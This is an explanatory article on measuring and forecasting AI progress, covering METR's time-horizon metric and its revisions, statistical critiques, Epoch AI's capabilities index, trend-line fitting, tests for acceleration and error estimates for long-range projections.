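The horizon also isn't the share of jobs that AI can automate. The people METR times are new to the project, as a new hire or a freelancer would be, and the tasks are much tidier than most paid work. Kwa adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation. A model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to sort out.

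The figure also depends on the kind of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. A model with a ten-hour software horizon might therefore have a horizon of 6 to 15 minutes on those tasks. Kwa estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

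People would hand some work to an AI only if it succeeded at least 98% of the time, but METR can't measure horizons at 99%. Kwa estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. The arithmetic supports his estimate, since a model that passed all 300 tasks could still have a true failure rate of up to 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. Also, if 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99% at any length, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

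### Saturation reaches the time horizon

Task length measured in human time has no upper limit, but any given set of tasks has a longest one. None of METR's 228 tasks is longer than about 30 hours, and in early 2026 the suite began to have too few tasks that were hard for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes this happening with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model's horizon at the end of the year would be around 24 hours. By early March, after correcting a mistake in its curve fitting, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this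 suite.

Near the edge of the task suite, the estimated horizon depends increasingly on the shape of the curve rather than the data. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a 2026 METR note by Alexander Barry, gives an example. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks. When Barry changed the data so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, a strictly better record than its real one, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

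The cause is the rigid curve, which has only two adjustable numbers and predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks. A few unexpected failures on those tasks make the whole curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length, and there are no 100-hour tasks in the data to correct it. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, which shortens the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon almost doubles, to more than two hours, and an increase is what removing failures should produce.

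The same effect makes the 80% horizon less reliable than it looks. Barry's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, which is a tenth of its 50% horizon instead of the usual fifth. If the software company's model had such a shallow curve, it would need a 50% horizon of 800 hours rather than 400. Barry found that other reasonable curves raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss puts the error at an order of magnitude.

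A handful of tasks can also swing the longest horizons, which are based on little data. When Barry left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, most models' 50% horizons moved by 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to just over seven hours, almost entirely because of five machine learning tasks at which it was unusually good. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and Barry thinks the high scores are real.

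METR's November update adds tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. This raises the limit on the time horizons it can measure, but the title from Kinniment and colleagues includes the phrase "getting harder to measure", and part of the difficulty may be the concept of a time horizon itself. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up. It reserves long times for work in which each step depends on the ones before, such as debugging a complex system. Cotra points out that a month of software work usually splits into parts, and a year of it nearly always does. If that is generally true, a model that reliably does 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on projects of any size by dividing them up, and a measured horizon of 2,000 hours would add little information. She suspects this won't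 fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself be a two-month task.

### What changed when METR changed the tasks

The best way to test whether a trend holds on new tasks is to change the tasks, as METR did in January 2026 in *Time Horizon 1.1*. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and altered another 53, which brought the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

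It then retested 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Old models moved down and new ones moved up.

| Model | Old 50% horizon | New 50% horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

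Each new figure is within the old margin of error, or close to it, but the figures at the two ends of the trend line moved in opposite directions, which makes the line steeper. GPT-5 came out 877 days after the first GPT-4. On the old figures, its horizon was 26 times as long, which is 4.7 doublings, or one every 188 days. On the new figures, it was 61 times as long, which is 5.9 doublings, or one every 148 days. Across all the retested models, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. (METR calls this 20% more rapid. The doubling time is 21% shorter, which makes the growth rate 26% higher.) The horizon grows 4.6-fold in a year at the old rate and 6.9-fold at the new one.

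The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days. However, both versions use the same old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR could not easily rerun, so the agreement is less reassuring than it would be if every model had been rerun.

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it says happens when an organisation updates a pool of tasks without a rigid rule for choosing them. Growth was still exponential after the change, but its exact rate was different. A careful projection from this series would use both doubling times, 131 and 165 days.

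The missing human times matter for the same reason. Kwa argues that task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error that grows with task length wouldn't change the long-run doubling time much. He also reports his colleague Tom Cunningham's worry that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 because so few long tasks have been timed. If the tasks that determine GPT-5's horizon are really half as long as METR estimates, the pair in the last calculation would be 4.9 doublings apart, with one doubling every 178 days instead of every 148. Over a few years, guessed times on long tasks can matter about as much as the whole January revision.

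### Two outside checks

In November 2026 ErnestScribbler examined METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. METR treats each task's time as exactly known, but often only a few people attempted the task, some of them failed, and for some tasks nobody succeeded. When ErnestScribbler carried these uncertainties through to the final results, the confidence intervals on the horizons widened by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If two people finish in two hours and two others give up after five, METR records two hours, which is probably too short. Kwa explains that METR leaves failed attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

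As the last section reported, the doubling time still changed by less than 10%. If a systematic error made every horizon 2.3 times too long, every point would rise by the same distance on a logarithmic axis, and the slope of the line wouldn't change. At 131 days per doubling, the 28% to 47% difference from failed attempts amounts to about 47 to 73 days of progress.

Barry's corrections mostly go in the opposite direction. He estimates that a single person's time is usually within a factor of three of the task's true length, and that METR's expert estimates are usually within a factor of four. With data this noisy, METR has often overestimated the lengths of the tasks that look longest. His rough correction for this lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%. Nobody has yet combined the two corrections, so it isn't known whether they cancel.

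ErnestScribbler's result supports projecting the trend, but it covers only errors in timing and leaves METR's tasks unchanged. New tasks moved the doubling time since 2023 by 21%, more than any of ErnestScribbler's variations did. Barry, too, considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in the horizons.

A month earlier, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, had tested a different assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). METR's curve treats each doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty for a model, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log t in the formula with a flexible curve that can only rise, and fitted it to the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range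 but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a typical 25-minute task in the suite is barely harder for a model than a typical 3-minute one.

Equal multiples of the time horizon therefore don't take equal amounts of improvement. Going from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

To check that the flexible curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly hid a fifth of the task families, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the hidden results. Both versions of their curve were more accurate than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of these the new horizons were outside METR's confidence intervals. The methods give nearly the same horizons for the strongest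 models.

Nguyen and Fithian assume for their purposes that METR measured the human times well, so noise in those times might explain part of the flat stretch. But noise should also blur the rest of the range, where the line is close to straight.

Their method also gives each model an ability score that doesn't involve human time. Oddly, after rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and better than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good graph of ability, even if the hours on its axis are slightly wrong. A reader can extend the line with some confidence as a measure of ability, but converting it back into hours requires knowing how difficulty rises with task length, and nobody has data on that beyond about 30 hours. If difficulty levels off again there, horizons could shoot up with little real improvement, and if it rises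 steeply, they could grow slowly despite large improvements.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's alternative gives up human time and combines many existing benchmarks. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is a single score that places models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. Ho and colleagues, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, set out the method, which borrows from *item response theory*. Examiners use this theory to estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the record of who got what right. In the ECI, AI models take the place of the pupils and whole benchmarks take the place of the questions:

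score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, so a model scores 50% when C equals D. The slope α is low for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions and high for one whose questions are roughly equal in difficulty. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

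Models that have taken more than one test make it possible to put the benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose that an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 1, and that an old model scores 50% on the easy test. A middle model scores 88% on the easy test, which puts it 2 units above the old one, since σ(2) = 0.88. It scores 27% on the hard test, which puts that test's difficulty 1 unit above the middle model, since σ(−1) = 0.27. A new model scores 73% on the hard test, which puts it 1 unit above that difficulty. The new model is therefore 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 units above the old one, although no single test could have measured them both properly. When a benchmark saturates, a harder one can extend the scale, provided that enough models have taken both.

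The ECI's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, and the public index uses a different scale, so a 10% higher ECI doesn't mean that a model is 10% more capable. Differences between scores are still meaningful. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

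To make the numbers easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues converted them into time horizons. They took models with both an ECI score and a METR horizon, fitted a line to about 60% of them and tested it on the rest. The line is

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This gives e^1.32, or 3.8 minutes, for GPT-4 and e^5.20, or about 180 minutes, for GPT-5. METR's January figures are 3.5 and 214 minutes. The fit accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (an R² of 0.85). Single benchmarks usually did worse, with a median R² of 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but it had only about ten models, and a high R² is easy to get with so few.

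Because the conversion is exponential, an error of only 0.1 in C changes the horizon by 45%. When the paper came out, the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, so the line would give the best model a horizon twice as long as the tenth's. A growth rate of 0.55 units a year converts to a 7.6-fold increase in the horizon each year, or a doubling about every four months.

That figure doesn't independently confirm METR's doubling time, because Ho and colleagues used METR's horizons to fit the line. The R² is also less impressive than it looks, since almost any two measures that rise with each generation of models will correlate. A converted horizon is also subject to the limits of METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that converted horizons at 80% success are 33 and 41 times longer than the figures that OpenAI and Google report for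 their own internal work.

A single number also doesn't show what a model is good at. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies aim for different skills. They also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all models still score close to the bottom on them, where the curve is flat and a score provides little information.

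### Which measure to use

The remaining candidate is training compute, which measures what developers put into a model rather than what the model can do. It isn't near a ceiling, covers every generation, and doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test questions. But it doesn't account for better algorithms, which the International AI Safety Report estimates bring a 2- to 6-fold gain a year. At that rate, two models trained with equal compute two years apart could differ 4-fold to 36-fold in *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted upward for better algorithms. Training compute also leaves out what a model gains from reasoning longer when someone uses it.

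| Measure | What it suits | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Comparing current models on one kind of work, while scores are in the middle of the range | Steady progress looks like a surge and then a plateau, and makers pick tasks that models are about to master |
| Time horizon | Projecting software and research skills over a year or more, in units that a manager understands | The hours look like running time or a share of jobs, the longest horizons rest on few timed tasks, and equal multiples can be unequal steps |
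| ECI | Comparing many models over several years, and looking for a change of pace across many skills | Its units mean nothing by themselves, one number hides specialised skills, and conversion into hours magnifies small errors |
| Training compute | Checking whether the resources behind a trend are still growing | It ignores better algorithms and longer reasoning, and growth in compute is not growth in usefulness |

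A measure can be unsuitable for a decision if it is unreliable at the threshold that matters. The regulator in the last section wanted to exempt programming projects of more than 40 hours, and used the time horizon to estimate when models would reach that length. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its January suite, so the regulator could not use that suite to tell whether a model had reached 40. METR could measure a threshold of ten hours. Keeping the 40-hour threshold would mean timing paid workers on many 40-hour tasks, which is expensive and is presumably why METR had timed so few of them.

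## Fit the trend and project it

To project the time horizon, an analyst fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, using only models that were the best available when they came out. The slope gives a doubling time, which gives a projected horizon for any later date. A spreadsheet can fit the line in seconds, but choosing which years to include is harder and can change the projection more than any other step.

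### Fitting the line

METR and Epoch AI normally keep only models that beat every earlier release, because releasing a weak model doesn't make the best one worse. METR's January 2026 results keep OpenAI's o3, which has a horizon of 121 minutes, but drop Claude Opus 4, which was released a month later and has a horizon of 101 minutes. This filter raises the results slightly, because a model with a lucky score gets onto the list and keeps slightly better successors off it.

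Seven models that pass the filter are enough to show the method. The logarithms are in base 2, so one unit is one doubling.

| Model | Released | Days since the first | Horizon (minutes) | Log₂ of horizon | Horizon on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.81 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 237 | 3.6 | 1.85 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 426 | 5 | 2.32 | 15 |
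| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 713 | 60 | 5.91 | 67 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 764 | 121 | 6.92 | 88 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 877 | 214 | 7.74 | 159 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 986 | 320 | 8.32 | 284 |

A least-squares fit picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical gaps between line and points. If x is the number of days, y is the logarithm, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, then

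slope = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)² = 5,981 / 781,891 = 0.00765 doublings a day

doubling time = 1 / slope = 131 days

METR's own fit since 2023 uses eleven models and also gives 131 days.

The last column is worth checking before projecting the line. The line is too low for the first model, too high for the next three and too low for the last three. Random scatter rarely produces such a regular pattern. A straight line misses this way when the points curve upward, so progress may have sped up partway through.

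If it did, a line through the later models alone should be steeper. Dropping the two models from 2023 cuts the doubling time to 90 days (METR gets 89 for its models since 2024). But also dropping GPT-4o, so that the fit starts in 2025, raises it to 120 days. GPT-4o came just before a twelvefold rise in nine months, so starting the fit there makes the whole line steeper. (METR also tested models from in between, such as o1-preview, so the rise was less sudden than the table suggests.) Four models in nine months can't establish a trend, but they show that a later start needn't give a faster rate.

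### One year ahead from Claude Opus 4.5

Claude Opus 4.5 makes a good starting point because a year has passed since its release. METR put its horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729. METR later corrected a mistake that affected its measurements, but this example uses the January figures so that the starting point and the doubling times come from the same analysis.

At 131 days per doubling, the horizon doubles 365 / 131 = 2.79 times in a year, which multiplies it by 6.9. The projected horizon is then about 2,200 minutes, or 37 hours. Multiplying both ends of the starting interval by 6.9 gives a range of 20 to 84 hours.

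| Models fitted | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Projected horizon, November 2026 | With the starting interval carried through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× | 19 hours | 10 to 44 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× | 37 hours | 20 to 84 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× | 92 hours | 49 to 209 hours |

Every row uses the same formula, and all three fits include the most recent models. Changing only the first year changes the result by a factor of almost five.

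The usual error bars don't show this. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which gives a projection of 26 to 57 hours. Its interval for the trend since 2019, calculated on the older tasks, is 162 to 223 days, which gives 17 to 25 hours. The two projected ranges don't overlap. Each interval accounts for chance in which tasks METR used, but is calculated as if one straight line fits the whole period. Reporting only one interval leaves out the largest source of doubt.

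For the middle row, the error in the starting point and the error in the slope can be combined. The starting horizon could be 2.28 times higher, and the slope could add another factor of 1.54. If the two errors are independent, their logarithms combine like the sides of a right triangle:

√((ln 2.28)² + (ln 1.54)²) = 0.93, and e^0.93 = 2.5

The upper end is therefore 2.5 × 37, or about 93 hours, and the lower end, calculated the same way, is about 18 hours. The true range is probably a bit wider, because the errors aren't independent. If Opus 4.5 got a lucky score, both the starting point and the slope are too high.

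An error in the starting point multiplies every later projection by the same factor, while an error in the slope compounds over time. The top of the starting interval is 4.3 times the bottom. The fastest and slowest lines differ by that same factor after 342 days, and by a factor of 22 after two years. Measuring today's best model better would help with a forecast for next spring but do little for one about 2029.

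### What the next year's models showed

Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 came from the same choice of lines. The slowest line, the long-run rate, implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she thought the pace might have picked up, so she went slightly higher, towards the other lines. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

For the release date of Claude Opus 4.6, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, the three lines projected a horizon of 7 to 10 hours. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was 12 hours, above all three projections, but its very wide interval included them. Cotra was right to conclude that her forecast looked too low, but she still couldn't tell from the new point which of the faster lines to use.

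Readers can compare the projections with METR's November update, which has longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing reporting by The Information, says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task frontier models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

A work week is about 40 hours, close to the 37 projected by the middle line, which was fitted to data since 2023. Some of that accuracy is luck, because "about a work week" is a round figure and comes from a different set of tasks. The last time METR changed its tasks, GPT-5's horizon moved by 55%. Even the slowest line reached 44 hours at the top of its interval. The fastest line did worst, since its interval started at 49 hours.

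The reported doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between the January figures of 131 and 89. Horizons that double at that rate grow tenfold in a year, so 320 minutes would have become 54 hours. Reaching exactly 40 hours in a year would require a doubling every 126 days. Both reported figures can still hold, because they would agree if Opus 4.5's true horizon were about 239 minutes, which is well inside its interval.

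The slowest trend line is less credible now than it was a year ago. It averages over a period when the best models were GPT-2 and GPT-3, and anyone who relied on it alone would have expected half the progress that occurred.

### Whether progress has sped up

Picking the faster trend line because it looks right is risky, since the last few points on a noisy chart often seem to show a new trend. A better test is to hide the later points, fit several curves to the earlier ones, and see which curve best predicts the hidden points.

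METR compared three curves in its original work on models up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted the horizons much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola. That comparison included few reasoning models. In April 2026 Epoch AI published a larger one, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, which used four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
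- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index, which combines several tests from school competition problems up to FrontierMath
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which a model writes code for unusual machine learning problems

It fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, t is time and the other letters are numbers that the fit adjusts.

| Curve | Form | What it implies |
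|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Progress at a constant rate |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump, a change of pace, or both, when reasoning models arrived |
| Broken line | One line, or two joined at a date chosen from the data | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gentle acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Pace rises by a fixed amount each year |
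| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Acceleration whose strength depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Pace multiplies by a fixed factor each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Progress becomes infinite at date t₀ |

Because the time horizon is already expressed as a logarithm here, the single line means a fixed doubling time, and the exponential means that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

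Epoch AI then tested how well each curve would have predicted later models. For the time horizon, it first fitted the curves to data up to January 2024 and compared their predictions with the later results. It then added the next model to the fitted data, predicted the rest again, and repeated this to the end of the series. The main score was the prediction error on models released within six months of the last one in the fit. A curve with more adjustable parameters will always fit old data more closely, but it won't necessarily predict new data better.

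Epoch AI also tried four ways of preparing the data. One kept only record-setting models, as METR does, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the records into daily values, one with smoothing between records and one without, so that a burst of releases wouldn't count more than a quiet month. The main conclusions were the same with all four.

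The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single line since 2023. Across the three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump in performance and have since improved about two to three times as fast as other models. If a doubling took eight months at the slower rate, it would take about two and a half to four months at the faster one.

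The jump affects a projection differently from the faster pace because a jump happens only once. A single line fitted across it counts the jump as ordinary growth and projects similar growth every year. GPT-4o has this effect on the fit that starts in 2024, which may explain why the 89-day line overshot.

The reasoning split still benefits from hindsight that the replay can't remove. Epoch AI fitted the curves without the later data, but the people who chose the curves already knew that reasoning models had done well. A forecaster in the summer of 2024, before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, couldn't have drawn the second line. The result is good evidence that the pace changed, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the change or could predict the next one.

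Epoch AI restricted most of the eight curves to a constant or rising pace, so those curves can't show a slowdown, and none of the eight is a sigmoid. Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up, and the results don't show whether it is about to slow.

On any one measure, several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well as the reasoning split, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. A six-month test is unlikely to distinguish these curves. Suppose one series doubles every 120 days, while another takes 120 days for its first doubling and 10% less time for each later one. After six months the second series is only about 4% ahead, a gap no existing test of AI could detect. After three years the first has grown 560-fold and the second about nine-million-fold, and a few months later the second becomes infinite. Both could pass Epoch AI's test equally well, so a good score at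 six months doesn't justify projecting an accelerating curve for three years. A straight line on the logarithmic chart, refitted often, is the safer default.

The pace may already have changed again. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled since October 2025. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR thinks AI's own research work probably explains most of the increase. If that is right, a line fitted to models up to Opus 4.5 is too flat for Anthropic's later models. The reported 3.6-month doubling time doesn't show a break of that size, but a fit over several years would barely show a recent one.

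### Why the gains may not be general

The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models taking this test get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real acceleration.

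The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Newsroom America cites choosing a research direction as an example of work that lacks this advantage.

So the acceleration may be mainly in verifiable tasks, and a projection at the 131-day or 110-day rate is safest for those. For work that nobody can score automatically, the older, slower pace may be more accurate, or there may be no measured pace at all. METR's November tests of judgement can't settle this, because a single round of tests can't show a rate of change.

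A computer scores WeirdML by checking how accurately a model's code classifies data, so the benchmark can't prove that progress stops where automatic checking stops. If the result is real, it suggests more narrowly that progress speeds up on the particular verifiable tasks and conditions that developers train for. A company whose work is easy to check but unusual should take that possibility seriously. Deciding between the two explanations would require a measure of hard-to-check work that covers several generations of models, and few candidates exist.

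### How error grows with distance

The current AI trend is too young for anyone to check a five-year projection yet, but other technologies have longer records. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. From each possible starting year, they used the previous five yearly changes to forecast later costs, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This produced 6,391 forecasts looking up to 20 years ahead.

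Their model is a *random walk with drift*. If y is the logarithm of cost, then

y this year = y last year + μ + n

Here μ is the drift (the average yearly change) and n is a random shock. The forecast starts from the latest value and adds μ for each year ahead.

Projecting from a fitted line assumes that shocks are temporary, so if one model scores above the line, the next should fall back towards it. A random walk instead assumes that shocks are permanent and that progress continues from the new level. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, particularly for forecasts a short time ahead.

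In AI, the gains from a breakthrough such as reasoning models last, which favours starting from the latest model. But METR's horizons contain far more measurement error than a list of prices does, and that error disappears when someone measures again, which favours starting from the line. The choice hardly matters for Opus 4.5, because the line gives 284 minutes on the model's release date instead of 320, a difference of about 23 days of progress.

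The random walk also gives a formula for how wrong a forecast is likely to be. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes,

expected squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The τ in the last bracket comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, which would cause error even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift, and it becomes the larger term in long-range forecasts. The fraction in the middle accounts for the difficulty of estimating the size of the shocks from a short record.

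Taking the square root gives the typical error, shown here in multiples of K.

| Yearly changes on record | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead | 5 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| 7 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

The trend from 2023 to the end of 2025 contains only about three yearly changes. With m = 3, the formula divides by zero. Three changes give so little information about the size of the shocks that the expected squared error is infinite.

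More frequent releases wouldn't fix this, because the estimated drift in a random walk is just the last value minus the first, divided by the years between them. A hundred extra models between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 would help show how much the path fluctuates, but only more years would improve the estimate of its slope.

Growth has been uneven. The best horizon among the models in the first table hardly changed between March 2023 and March 2024, but by March 2025 it was about 17 times longer. Opus 4.6 had increased it a further twelvefold by March 2026. A forecaster in early 2024 who looked only at the previous year would have seen a plateau.

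To put numbers on the error for AI, we need a value for K. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks, roughly

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly rate of improvement

A doubling every 196 days is a rate of 1.29 a year in natural logarithms, which gives K = 1.0. This extrapolates the relation well beyond its data, since the fastest technology in the data set, DNA sequencing, had a rate of 0.84. The relation also describes costs, and time horizons might behave differently. The result is still more informative than a projection without an error estimate.

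With K = 1.0 and the seven years of data since 2019, the typical error after one year is a factor of e^1.3, or 3.7. The slowest projection for November 2026 was 19 hours, so any result from 5 to 72 hours would have been unremarkable. The typical error grows to a factor of 7 after two years and 36 after five.

These errors look smaller when converted to time. At this rate the horizon grows 3.6-fold a year, so a 3.7-fold error means being about one year early or late. The typical error is a year and a half for a two-year forecast and a little under three years for a five-year forecast. Most plans can work despite errors of this size if they allow for them from the start.

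The formula probably understates the error, for two reasons. Shocks tend to come in runs, with good years following good years, and Farmer and Lafond had to extend their model to allow for this. They also chose their technologies with hindsight. They would have dropped a technology that improved and then stalled if it failed their test for a clear overall fall in cost. Nuclear electricity, which became more expensive, was among the 13 they excluded. Their record is therefore better evidence of how much a lasting trend fluctuates than of how often a promising trend ends.

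Even with those limits, they could estimate a roughly 5% chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. A buyer can use that probability to decide how much risk to take, which a single projected price doesn't allow.

The software company from the earlier sections can now estimate dates for its decision. It was waiting for a 50% horizon of about 400 hours, at which a model could do the company's two-week tickets four times out of five. That is 75 times the horizon of Opus 4.5, or 6.2 doublings. As of November 2025, the three lines reach that horizon in June 2027, February 2028 and March 2029, a spread of 21 months.

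If the best horizon is now about 40 hours, only another tenfold increase remains, or 3.3 doublings. The same three rates give September 2027, January 2028 and September 2028. One more year of data has nearly halved the spread and barely moved the middle date. Farmer and Lafond's formula suggests a typical error of about a year at this distance, so 2027 and 2029 both remain quite possible. The company should probably hire this year's junior programmers, avoid promising them posts that depend on models still being unable to do the work in 2028, and fit the line again before the next hiring round.

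## Test whether the curve itself shows a plateau

Every projection so far assumes the trend line stays straight. If horizons levelled off at 300 hours, the software company waiting for a 400-hour horizon would never get it, and a straight-line fit would not show the plateau.

The usual formula for a sigmoid is

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Here h(t) is the time horizon on date t, K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and t0 is the midpoint, the date on which the horizon reaches half the ceiling. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term is much bigger than the 1 beside it. Dropping the 1 leaves

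h(t) ≈ (K × e^(−r × t0)) × e^(rt)

which is ordinary exponential growth. K and t0 now appear only in the first bracket, multiplied together, so early data can fix the value of the bracket but not K or t0 separately. A ceiling twice as high, with a midpoint one doubling time later, gives the same early curve.

### Two ceilings, one set of points

The line fitted to seven models in the last section doubles every 131 days. The table shows that line bent towards a ceiling of 100 or 10,000 hours.

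| Date | Straight line | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (GPT-4o) | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| February 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 67 minutes | 66 minutes | 67 minutes |
| August 2025 (GPT-5) | 159 minutes | 155 minutes | 159 minutes |
| November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 284 minutes | 271 minutes | 284 minutes |
| November 2026 | 33 hours | 25 hours | 33 hours |
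| November 2027 | 225 hours | 69 hours | 220 hours |
| November 2028 | 1,554 hours | 94 hours | 1,345 hours |

The two sigmoids differ by 5% at the last data point and by a factor of 14 three years later. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, which is too wide to detect a 5% difference.

A sigmoid that has reached a given percentage of its ceiling is the same percentage below the matching exponential. For example, a horizon at 5% of its ceiling is 5% below the exponential, and one at 20% is 20% below.

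METR gives this problem as a reason for not fitting a sigmoid, since small differences in early data can yield "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. It also calls the sigmoid a poor fit because the growth of horizons has shown no sign of slowing. This second reason is weaker, because a sigmoid with a high enough ceiling fits as well as an exponential, so the lack of a slowdown rules out only low ceilings.

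A sigmoid makes some predictions that early data can contradict. Its growth rate is r(1 − h/K), so its doubling time can only get longer. By the midpoint, the doubling time is twice what it was at the start, and the horizon can never double again.

### A midpoint in the past

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that AI had already passed the midpoint of a sigmoid curve. (This is the University of Pennsylvania preprint that Samuel Hammond used against people who underestimate AI.) They took METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, measured on METR's older set of tasks. In its original paper, METR had reported that a sigmoid fitted to its data put the midpoint far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted one to the newer data and got a midpoint of 6 June 2025.

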